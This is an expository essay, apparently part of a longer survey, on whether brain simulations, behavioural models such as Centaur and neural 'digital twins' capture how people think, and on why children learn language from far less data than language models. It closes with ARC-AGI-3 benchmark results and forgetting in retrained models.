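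Researchers at the same centre in Jülich use much smaller models to study the brain. Golosio and colleagues also ran a model of the 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex. It has 4.1 million neurons and represents each area by a single square millimetre. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a Jülich model of one hemisphere of the human cortex with only 3.5 million neurons.

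The Digital Brain came closest of the brain-sized simulations to a test against real people. Its creators adjusted it until its activity resembled functional MRI scans made during a visual task. Zanichelli and colleagues report a correlation above 0.98 in the regions that received input and 0.75 across the cortex, and say the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain. But each point in a scan averages the activity of at least hundreds of thousands of neurons. Many different networks could produce the same average, so a good match is weak evidence that the individual neurons behave correctly.

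Feng and colleagues offer less validation. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a "normal" and an "epilepsy" version of their model, and describe the first as more stable. Their work demonstrates that a computer can run a network of the model's size. They call it whole-brain simulation, but it isn't a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense because it doesn't match a brain's outputs.

Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the mouse cortex model and co-wrote the 2025 emulation report, made the same distinction about his own model, telling GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or inaccurate. He thinks simulations the size of a monkey's brain are now technically feasible, but would need far more experimental data to be realistic. CerebroSim has about 675,000 times as many neurons as the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, but the fly model is much closer to an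 emulation because its connections come from a real fly and experiments have tested its predictions.

### Removing details one at a time

Modellers can use small animals to find out which details matter. A model of a worm or a fly fits on a single chip, so they can include every detail they can measure. They could check this full model against living animals, then simplify it one step at a time by replacing multi-compartment neurons with point neurons, removing gap junctions, holding synaptic strengths constant or switching off neuromodulators. If a change makes the predictions worse, the detail it removed contributed to the model's accuracy.

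How much biological detail a simulation appears to need would depend on the test. ZAPBench, a public benchmark, tests how well models predict 30 seconds of activity in over 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish from the preceding 10 seconds. Its recordings contain one image per second, so a model could score well while getting the timing of every spike wrong. ZAPBench also can't show whether millisecond timing matters or whether a model would retain a memory two days later. To test these, researchers need faster recordings of how neurons respond when others are silenced, and experiments that follow the same animals as they learn.

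Results from a fly might not carry over to people, whose pyramidal neurons seem to be more complex than a rat's, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison in a piece of mouse cortex that they had recorded, stimulated and then mapped. If point neurons with a good plasticity rule predicted lasting memories and the effects of new interventions as well as the full model did, in both the fly and the mouse, a human emulation would probably need a few petabytes of memory and a machine not much larger than those that already exist. If the predictions failed whenever modellers left out the chemistry inside the cells, the computing requirements would rise towards the upper end of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, and a scan of the wiring would not be enough to build the model.

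## Whether matching human behaviour captures how people think

Behavioural models can avoid the problem of biological detail by leaving out the brain. Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, does not represent neurons, and the last stage of its training took about five days on a single chip. If it also reached its predictions the way people reach their decisions, researchers could use it to study the mind with far less computing than an emulation would need. They could also expect it to stay accurate in situations that nobody had recorded, but they have no assurance of this if it only matches people's choices.

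### How Centaur learned to predict choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 experiments into ordinary English for *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, every choice and its outcome. Many of the experiments are "bandit" tasks, in which participants repeatedly choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others test memory, decisions about gambles or category learning.

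The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on these transcripts. They left its original weights alone and added a small adjustment to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, Y its output, W the original table of weights, and α the size of the adjustment. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. L₁ would then be 8,000 by 8 and L₂ 8 by 8,000, so training would change only 128,000 numbers. Across the whole model, the additions came to 0.15% of Llama's size. Training used the ordinary imitation loss but counted only the participants' choices, so predicting the wording of the instructions did not reduce the loss.

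Centaur is therefore almost entirely Llama. Whatever process it uses to predict people, most of the machinery came from training on general text.

### New people and new experiments

Binz and colleagues held back data from a tenth of the participants for testing. They compared Centaur with Llama and 14 specialised models, mostly the best that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. The table shows the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person made, calculated from the average loss as e^(−loss).

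| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from Psych-101 | 19% | 15% | None |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It had an advantage, because each specialised model used a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adjust its predictions to an individual's habits using the earlier part of the transcript.

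The tests on new experiments differ in how far they depart from Psych-101. One test replaced a story about spaceships looking for treasure with one about magic carpets, but kept the structure of the task. Another changed the structure by using three slot machines instead of two. Centaur's lead on that test looks very large partly because the specialised model, which the team had fitted to the two-machine game, did little better than guessing. The reasoning test is the furthest from Psych-101, though Llama's original training data may have included similar puzzles. Fine-tuning Llama on other experiments still improved its results on this test.

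In all these tests, Centaur was given what the person had done so far. Binz and colleagues also ran simulations in which it was given only its own earlier choices, so that any unhuman tendency could build up over a session. In one slot-machine game, it scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. In another game, each first choice usually leads to a particular one of two places, where a second choice may win a reward. Some people repeat a first choice whenever it ends in a reward. Others switch if they reached the reward by an unlikely route. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two, as the human players did.

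### The comparison with brain scans

Binz and colleagues next compared Centaur's internal activity with the brain's. Another team had scanned 94 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity, while each made 300 choices in the two-stage game. For every person and brain region, Binz and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the region's activity from the numbers inside Centaur, then tested it on scans they hadn't used for fitting. The predictions based on Centaur were consistently better than those based on Llama, and much better than those based on a conventional cognitive model.

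They repeated the analysis with scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the gain wasn't statistically significant in any single layer. This suggests that training on experiments didn't reduce Llama's existing resemblance to brain activity during reading, but it is very weak evidence of a closer match.

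Even the stronger result has limited meaning, because a fitted formula links the model to the brain, as a trained decoder did in the digital sphinx. Any system that tracks recent rewards will contain numbers that rise and fall with the brain's own record of them. A formula can pick out those numbers even if the two systems calculate them differently.

### Predicting choices without the task

People's choices contain patterns that have little to do with the task. Suppose that a participant repeats the previous choice 80% of the time. A rule that always gives repetition an 80% chance has an average loss of

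−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50

which corresponds to 61% in the table above. The rule ignores the slot machines and their payouts completely, yet 61% is higher than the specialised models' average of 57%.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's lead comes from patterns of this kind. They separated the task description from the choice history and found that Centaur could beat specialised models without the description. Without the history, it did worse than the specialised models in other tasks.

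Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

| Change | What remained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the instructions | What the participant saw, chose and won | Better than specialised models on all four tasks |
| Replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J" | The same | Better than specialised models on all four tasks |
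| Removed everything except the choices | A string of letters | Better than specialised models on two of the four |

When the instruction was changed to "press J every time", Centaur still predicted the varied choices of the original participants, whereas a person given that instruction would press J. Liu and Ding take this as evidence that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. But the rest of the transcript still showed someone pressing other keys, so anyone predicting that person's next choice would be right to conclude that they were ignoring the instruction. The test would be fairer if real participants had received the new instruction and the transcript recorded what they did.

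The result with the string of letters is harder to explain away, because the string doesn't show which choices were rewarded. Centaur still predicted people's choices better on two tasks than models that had all this information. However, it did significantly better with the full transcript on all four tasks, so it also uses the information about the task in the transcript. Liu and Ding add that their results don't invalidate the general approach, and that the original transcripts may have helped simply because they resembled the training data.

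People tend to repeat their choices, and a good model should include this tendency. But a model that captures it can predict behaviour well while accounting poorly for everything else. Binz and colleagues' simulations from scratch partly address this problem, because Centaur had no earlier human choices to draw on, though they covered only three kinds of experiment. A fairer comparison would give the specialised models a term for repetition and let their parameters vary between people.

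Other critics looked for things Centaur can do that people can't. Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed. Digit recall is a particularly clear case of a different mechanism, because a person has to hold a telephone number in mind, while a language model's input still contains the number when it has to repeat it.

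Centaur's uncertainty about a choice may indicate how hard people find it, even if the model gives absurd reaction times when asked for them in milliseconds. In the original paper, Binz and colleagues found that this uncertainty helped to predict how long a person took to choose, in a statistical model that accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for the specialised models.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects more generally to treating behavioural similarity as a sign of a shared mechanism, and calls for careful examination of the training data. *Centaur: A model without a theory* is also critical but considers Psych-101 a valuable resource. Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory of cognition. They acknowledge that Psych-101 leans towards participants from Western, educated and rich societies, has little information about individual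 differences, and leaves out any experiment that doesn't work as text.

### From a good predictor to an explanation

Centaur can help psychologists improve their theories, though it isn't a theory itself. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate a possible explanation of the choices. The explanation was that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

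This rule missed some choices that Centaur predicted well, in which people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of counting good ratings and trusting the better expert. The new model is a line or two of algebra that a psychologist can read and try to refute. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, it scored 71.7, compared with 181.7 for the strict rule and 72.5 for Centaur.

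Later work has reduced the need for Centaur in this process. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method from Rmus and colleagues in which a language model writes candidate theories as short computer programs. Without fine-tuning, the programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best hand-designed models. If a short program predicts people's behaviour just as well, Centaur's billions of weights are no evidence that the underlying human process is complicated.

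Zhu and colleagues, whose work the same survey covers, trained a language model to reason in words before predicting people's risky choices, rewarding it for correct predictions. They found that the reasoning causally affected the predictions' accuracy. This is evidence about how the model reached its answers, but the participants may have decided for different reasons.

### Same answers, different reasons

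Suppose Ann and Ben can take £5 or gamble on winning £20. Ann multiplies the prize by the chance of winning and gambles if the result is more than £5. Ben gambles whenever the chance is above one in four, without multiplying anything.

Ann and Ben will make the same choices however often a psychologist varies the chance of winning, because 25% of £20 is £5. A model could predict both perfectly without containing either rule. Only a change to the prize separates them. If the prize rises to £40 and the chance is 20%, the gamble is worth £8, so Ann takes it and Ben doesn't. Changing the story from slot machines to racehorses wouldn't separate them, which is why the magic carpet story was a weak test of mechanism.

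Many hidden processes can produce the same behaviour, and this problem gets worse as the model has to cover more of a person's life. An extreme case is Zanichelli and colleagues' example of a language model trained on a diary, which would probably invent any memory the diary left out. A million-word diary contains perhaps ten million bits of information, at a generous ten bits per word. Recording one bit for each of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would take 17 million times as many bits.

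This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because people have much in common. A language model can learn from other writers that most children have a favourite toy and are afraid of something, but not what this writer's toy was. A better model would make more plausible guesses, but if two different childhoods would have led to the same diary, no method of training on the diary could reveal which one happened.

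For general AI, confusing Ann's rule with Ben's matters more than losing a private memory, because it leads to wrong predictions once circumstances change.

### Simulating named individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues tried to narrow this information gap in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) by interviewing 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer surveys as that person. On questions from the General Social Survey, the simulations matched participants' answers about 69% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer about 81% of the time. The headline accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

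The 85% score is the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers. This is a fair standard, like comparing a model of a worm with a second living worm, but it is easy to misread the score as meaning that a simulation agrees with the person on 85% of questions. Simulations based only on facts such as age, sex, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale, so the two-hour interview added 14 points.

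*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) later reported less encouraging results. It built simulations from people's answers to long questionnaires, then compared the simulations' answers with those people's answers in 19 new studies. The simulations were about 75% accurate, no better than simulations that used only demographic facts. The detailed personal information did improve the correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's answers, but only to about 0.2.

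Accuracy can be high while correlation is low because people often agree. As with the fly model's 95%, a model could score well by always predicting the most common answer, without identifying anyone who differs. That might satisfy a company that wants to know how a population will respond, but it would be a poor basis for claiming to have simulated a particular person, let alone how that person thinks.

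### Models fitted to brain activity

Brain recordings provide more information than behaviour does. Several groups now train large neural networks to predict such recordings, and they often loosely call the result a "digital twin". IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses the term for something that would recreate one brain, including its ability to learn and adapt. Ruohan Zhang, who led a review of the field at the University of Warwick, also requires a twin to represent a specific individual and to stay connected to that person's brain through new measurements, according to The Brighter Side News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Most existing "twins" predict brain activity but meet neither standard.

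The best-tested example covers part of a mouse's visual cortex. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on recordings of mice watching films. The network then predicted how neurons would respond to quite different images, such as moving dots. Researchers applied the model to more than 70,000 neurons from the MICrONS project, which had recorded activity in a piece of cortex before mapping it. The Debrief reports that the model's description of each neuron's responses was enough to predict the cell's anatomical type, branch features and connection patterns, although the model had never trained on anatomy.

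This is better evidence of a link to mechanism than anything Centaur has produced, because the anatomy was an independent check. But the network's internal connections may not correspond to the mouse's synapses. If neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect, a model that describes responses well will also predict connections, however it works inside. Andreas Tolias's group at Stanford is extending the approach with networks of about a billion parameters that take in neural activity, what the animal sees and how it behaves, according to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*.

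The ZAPBench benchmark tests forecasts of brain activity in a larval zebrafish whose connectome is still being mapped. Once the connectome is complete, modellers can measure how much the wiring helps by comparing forecasts made with and without the fish's real connections. If the forecasts don't improve, either the test is too easy or the models use the connections poorly.

Human recordings are much coarser. Meta trained TRIBE v2 on functional MRI from more than 700 volunteers who watched, listened to or read various material. The company claims the model can predict responses in new people, languages and tasks without further training. Researchers interviewed for IBM's *The brain in the machine* recommend using such models to generate hypotheses, but caution that the predictions still need testing in experiments.

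Another team adjusted simulations of 90 connected brain regions until they matched the scans of 6,986 people. The Brighter Side News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* reports that, in a comparison covering 2,018 of them, models of individuals fitted the scans 12% better on average than group models. The models' estimates of how excitable each region was also correlated with the region's volume of grey matter, which the team hadn't used to fit the models. The average correlation was 0.266, which means that either measure accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. This supports the models, but a different process could well have produced the same scans.

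### Stanford's digital brain

On 2 November 2026, Stanford University launched the most ambitious of these projects. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reports that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's permission to recruit participants.

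The project combines two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine shows where activity occurs to within about a millimetre but is slow. A wearable helmet detects the brain's magnetic fields from one millisecond to the next but can't locate their source precisely. The project will scan participants with each in turn while they watch, remember and describe scenes.

Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out a "super-resolution" hypothesis. A model that has to match both kinds of recording, along with behaviour, might represent brain activity in more detail than either scanner can detect, perhaps in detail comparable to recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

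Combining the scanners rules out some possibilities. If a point in the MRI image became active but the helmet detected nothing until half a second later, a model that predicted an immediate response would be wrong. But a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells. If two neighbouring neurons send ten spikes between them, neither scanner can show whether each sent five or one sent all ten. For super-resolution to work, the model would have to learn regularities that make one of these possibilities much more likely. The team could test the idea on patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, by using only the scans to predict what the electrodes record.

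Even without super-resolution, the model could be useful in medicine. Daniel Yamins, one of the Stanford researchers, told Chan that he would like to know where to disturb a diseased brain to return it to a healthy state. This is harder than predicting the brain's response to a film, because passive recordings give little information about cause and effect.

The Stanford plan came during a wider argument about the value of such models. Bingni Brunton, whose group built the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation must include the body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) says several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the approach.

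### Testing for a shared mechanism

The right kind of model depends on the purpose.

| Fitted to | Useful for | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Many people's choices | Planning experiments and finding patterns that theories miss | Several processes could explain the same choices |
| One person's interview or survey answers | Estimating how groups will respond | Often misses what makes the person different |
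| Scans of a whole brain | Suggesting which tasks and brain regions to study | Averages over tens of thousands of cells |
| Recordings of single neurons | Trying out thousands of images before testing a few on an animal | May fail when researchers silence a neuron |

To test whether Centaur shares a mechanism with people, researchers could add new mental demands to familiar experiments. Participants might have to choose the slot machine that pays least, decide within a second, or remember seven digits while they play. Centaur would have to predict their choices before the researchers collected any data. The researchers should compare its predictions with those of the original Llama and a rule based only on repetition, and with the choices of a second group of people doing the same tasks.

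Success would show that Centaur's predictions hold up out-of-distribution, but Llama might have learned enough psychology from its training text to predict that people make more mistakes when distracted. A stricter test would interfere with both the human brain and Centaur. Magnetic pulses through the skull can briefly disrupt part of a person's cortex. Researchers could disrupt a region whose activity Centaur predicts well, remove the matching pattern from Centaur's internal activity, and compare the resulting mistakes. They would also remove other patterns of the same size to check whether doing so has a similar effect.

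If people and Centaur made the same unusual mistakes, and only when matching parts of each were disrupted, they would very probably work partly by the same mechanism. Modelling behaviour would then offer some of the expected benefits of emulation with a tiny fraction of the resources. If Centaur predicted the choices of undisturbed people but made different mistakes from theirs when disrupted, it would have little in common with them beyond its outputs.

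## Whether people learn from less data than AI systems, and why

Centaur's predictions depend on a language model trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction as many words. If they need fewer because brains have a better learning rule, engineers have a strong reason to find out how it works. If the difference comes instead from what evolution gave children, or from everything they see and touch, AI may not need a new learning rule.

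The comparison also depends on the kind of learning. A language model may need trillions of words to become competent. It may then learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in one session but retain none of them afterwards.

### Counting words

Researchers estimate how many words children hear by extrapolating from samples, because nobody has recorded every word a child hears. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate of 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 a day, or about 11 million a year. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a range of 24 to 84 million for the first 12 years and rounds it up to 100 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million by college age.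 The usual figure of 100 million by adolescence is therefore reasonable, though perhaps a little high.

Developers count training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) gives 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. At 1.3 tokens per word, the ratio is

1.4 × 10¹² / 1.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² words

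1.1 × 10¹² / 10⁸ ≈ 11,000

| Model | Words in training | Multiple of a child's 100 million | Years of listening at 30,000 words a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.3 billion | 33 | 300 |
| Pythia-160m | 230 billion | 2,300 | 21,000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.1 trillion | 11,000 | 98,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose how much text their current models train on. Frank (2026) says in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that even open models routinely train on trillions of words. A model trained on ten trillion words would have had 100,000 times as many as a person who had encountered 100 million.

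These ratios exaggerate how much more data a model needs for the skills it shares with a child. Chinchilla's training text covered law, chemistry and many other subjects that few 12-year-olds know anything about. But small models need a lot of text even for basic grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested Pythia-160m on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. After training on 230 billion words, the model picked the grammatical sentence 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its small size partly explains the low score, since a version about two and a half times as large reached 81%.

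### What children get besides words

A child often hears the word "cup" while holding a cup. A model trained only on text has to learn what cups are from sentences that mention them, so each word gives it less information. For this reason, *Reading Without a Reader* treats its comparison with children as illustrative.

Children also take in a lot of data besides words. If a child's eyes deliver one megabyte of signal per second for 12 hours a day, that comes to about 190 terabytes by the age of 12. Chinchilla's 1.1 trillion words of training text, at six bytes each, take up about 6.5 terabytes. On this rough assumption, the child has received about 30 times as much raw data as the model.

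However, most of what a child sees is almost identical to what they saw a moment earlier, so there is probably much less to learn from a terabyte of visual data than from a terabyte of text. Children blind from birth still learn to speak fluently, so visual data can't be necessary for learning language.

Being able to act may matter more. Suppose someone wants to know the weight, between 1 and 1,000 grams, at which a kind of shelf breaks. If they choose each weight to halve the remaining range, they need ten tests. Someone who only watches other people put random weights on such shelves will typically need to see more than a thousand tests. A child who drops a cup to see what happens, or asks what something is called, is also choosing the next piece of data. A model can do this if it practises in an environment instead of training on a fixed collection of text, and its learning rule doesn't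 have to change.

### What fits in a genome

Evolution may also have built into people some of what AI systems must learn from data. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms.

The genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections, though. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

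3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

The cortex alone has roughly 10 billion neurons with about 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one neuron from 10 billion takes about 33 bits, so a complete list would need

10¹⁴ × 33 = 3.3 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 410 terabytes

That is about 550,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must therefore encode rules for building a brain, such as which cell types tend to connect, along with biases that make some things easier to learn than others. Development and experience have to supply the rest.

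The worm *C. elegans* is an exception because its genome could in principle list every connection between its neurons. The genome holds up to 200 million bits, and a table with one bit for every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons would take only about 91,000. But the wiring varies so much between individual worms that even this species doesn't seem to build its brain from such a list.

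*Machine learning and the need for innate foundations* (2019), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, suggests that the human brain's innate wiring is mostly in the brainstem and other regions below the cortex, which have far fewer neurons. That would fit Byrnes's division between a mostly innate steering subsystem and a cortex that learns. But even if these regions had only a billion neurons and the whole genome were devoted to them, the genome would contain only six bits per neuron.

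Supporters of behavioural modelling can use Zador's argument to explain part of the data gap. SelfAwarePatterns summarises the argument as two loops of learning, an outer one in which evolution acts across generations and an inner one within each animal's lifetime. A language model starts with random weights, so its training has to produce some of what people inherit through evolution as well as what they learn in childhood.

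The genome's size limits this explanation. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much as the genome. Evolution can't have given children the equivalent of a trained language model, and it certainly didn't give them English vocabulary, but it may have given them a brain that learns such things easily.

The small size of the genome offers some encouragement to supporters of neuroscience-inspired AI. Whatever makes people learn efficiently has to develop from less than a gigabyte of genetic instructions, most of which probably have little to do with the brain. It could still be hard to find, since biologists have the full sequence and still don't know how the brain learns. If Zador is right that animals learn quickly because of how their brains are wired at birth, an engineer who copied only the rule for changing synapses would miss the main advantage.

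### Language models on a child's budget

A fairer comparison is with a model trained on about as many words as a child hears. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers try to train the best language model they can on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in the smaller track. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) states that the competition aims to make training more efficient and to make experiments on models more relevant to people.

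BabyLM doesn't reproduce childhood very closely. Only about 40% of the original training text was intended or suitable for children, partly because fewer than 10 million words of transcribed speech to children were available. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the rules allow ten passes through the text and unlimited computing power. A model in the larger track can therefore process a billion words in total, while a child hears most sentences once.

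The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track of the 2025 BabyLM competition was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides of each gap. Edman and Fraser, who built it, had it change which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined masking with ordinary next-word prediction. These methods get more practice out of each sentence, because hiding different words creates a new exercise. They are useful engineering whether or not children learn this way. The 2026 round adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

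Models can learn some grammar from very little text. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* cites work by Huebner and colleagues in which a specially tuned model did well on a purpose-built test after training on 5 million tokens of speech addressed to children. Other tests show that a model can learn the wrong rule from a similar amount of data.

To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front: "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A simpler rule would move the first auxiliary and give "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Both rules work for short sentences such as "The dog can swim", which are most of what a small child hears. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) reports that networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children favoured questions formed by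 word order, an error that children very rarely make. The children compared were three to five years old, and American children hear roughly 10 to 33 million words by the age of three, so the networks may have needed more data. Still, this is better evidence of a real difference between children and networks than raw word counts are, because the amount and kind of language were close to a child's.

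*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects that a model trained on so little text mostly reflects the biases built into its architecture, optimiser and starting weights. This is a serious problem for anyone using BabyLM models to explain adult language. It also suggests that the right biases could greatly reduce the data a learner needs, and Zador thinks the genome provides such biases.

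### Word learning speeds up in children

Children need to hear a new word fewer times before they say it as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day. Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, measured how fast this change happens and looked for the same change in language models.

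His model of word learning can be written as

odds of saying a word = C · t^κ

where t is the child's age and C depends on how easy the word is and how efficiently the child learns. If κ is 1, each month of experience counts the same. If κ is larger, later experience counts for more. Frank fitted the model to vocabulary reports for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. The estimates of κ for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

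If a child has a 50% chance of saying a word at 20 months, a κ of 10.6 raises that chance to 73% at 22 months, compared with 52% if κ were 1.

Frank then trained GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much language as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how quickly each network's predictions of individual words improved with more data. κ stayed around 1, meaning that more data kept helping but the networks didn't get better at learning from it.

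The children's result is well supported as a description, since it holds in three languages, but its cause is uncertain. Parents report the words a child says, so κ also includes children's growing ability and willingness to talk. Children's memory and processing speed also improve over these years, whereas a network's architecture stays fixed during training. Frank's other candidate is learning to learn, in which children use the words and grammar they already know to work out the meaning of new words. He thinks the explanation is unlikely to be simple changes in the amount or order of the language children hear, because parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and putting easier text first hasn't improved language models.

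### Learning a new game

A large trained model can learn within a conversation, for example by using an invented word correctly once someone has defined it. Frank notes that this ability typically appears only after training on far more data than children receive. An adult also brings decades of experience to a new task, so a fair test of this kind of learning compares adults with trained models.

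ARC-AGI-3 is such a test, made up of small turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that people can solve every game, though not that every person solved all of them. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and counted the moves they needed. This count measures how much experience of a game a player needs, and ARC Prize defines AGI partly by that kind of efficiency.

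When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's paper on it. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes from one request to the next. The other, called Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories to fit the model's input.

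| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with no extra reasoning on its developer's harness than with maximum reasoning on the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features had already tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Press reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixed results from two harnesses, since Sol's score came from the standard one. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

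The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level was the median among people who finished it, so the comparison left out players who got stuck.

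TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that ARC Prize confirmed the result. TecStudio doesn't specify which harness was used. If it was the adapter, the score improved by only a tenth of a percentage point.

These scores are strong evidence that AI can match people at learning a small, unfamiliar world from limited experience, but weaker evidence about learning in general. The games have definite goals and, unlike a new job, they have fixed rules and give a score after every attempt. Some are also public, so developers could have trained their models on similar games.

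### Learning that lasts

An employee who learns something on Monday still knows it on Friday. A language model with frozen weights doesn't by itself. Retraining it can damage earlier skills, and a single artificial unit is enough to show why. Let its output be

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a unit that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is first trained to output 2 when both inputs are 1, and training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It is then trained only on a second task, which is to output 3 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. This raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is zero. The unit now outputs 4 on the first task, so it has forgotten that task. The weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would have solved both tasks, but training on the second task alone does not lower w₂.

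Mixing examples of the first task into the training would solve the problem here. But a large model would then have to repeat some of its old training whenever it learns something new. Monty avoids this repetition by keeping a separate model for each object.

Many AI systems write down what they have learned instead of updating their weights. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. Saved programs don't fade, and another copy of the model can use them immediately, whereas a person has to learn a colleague's skill.

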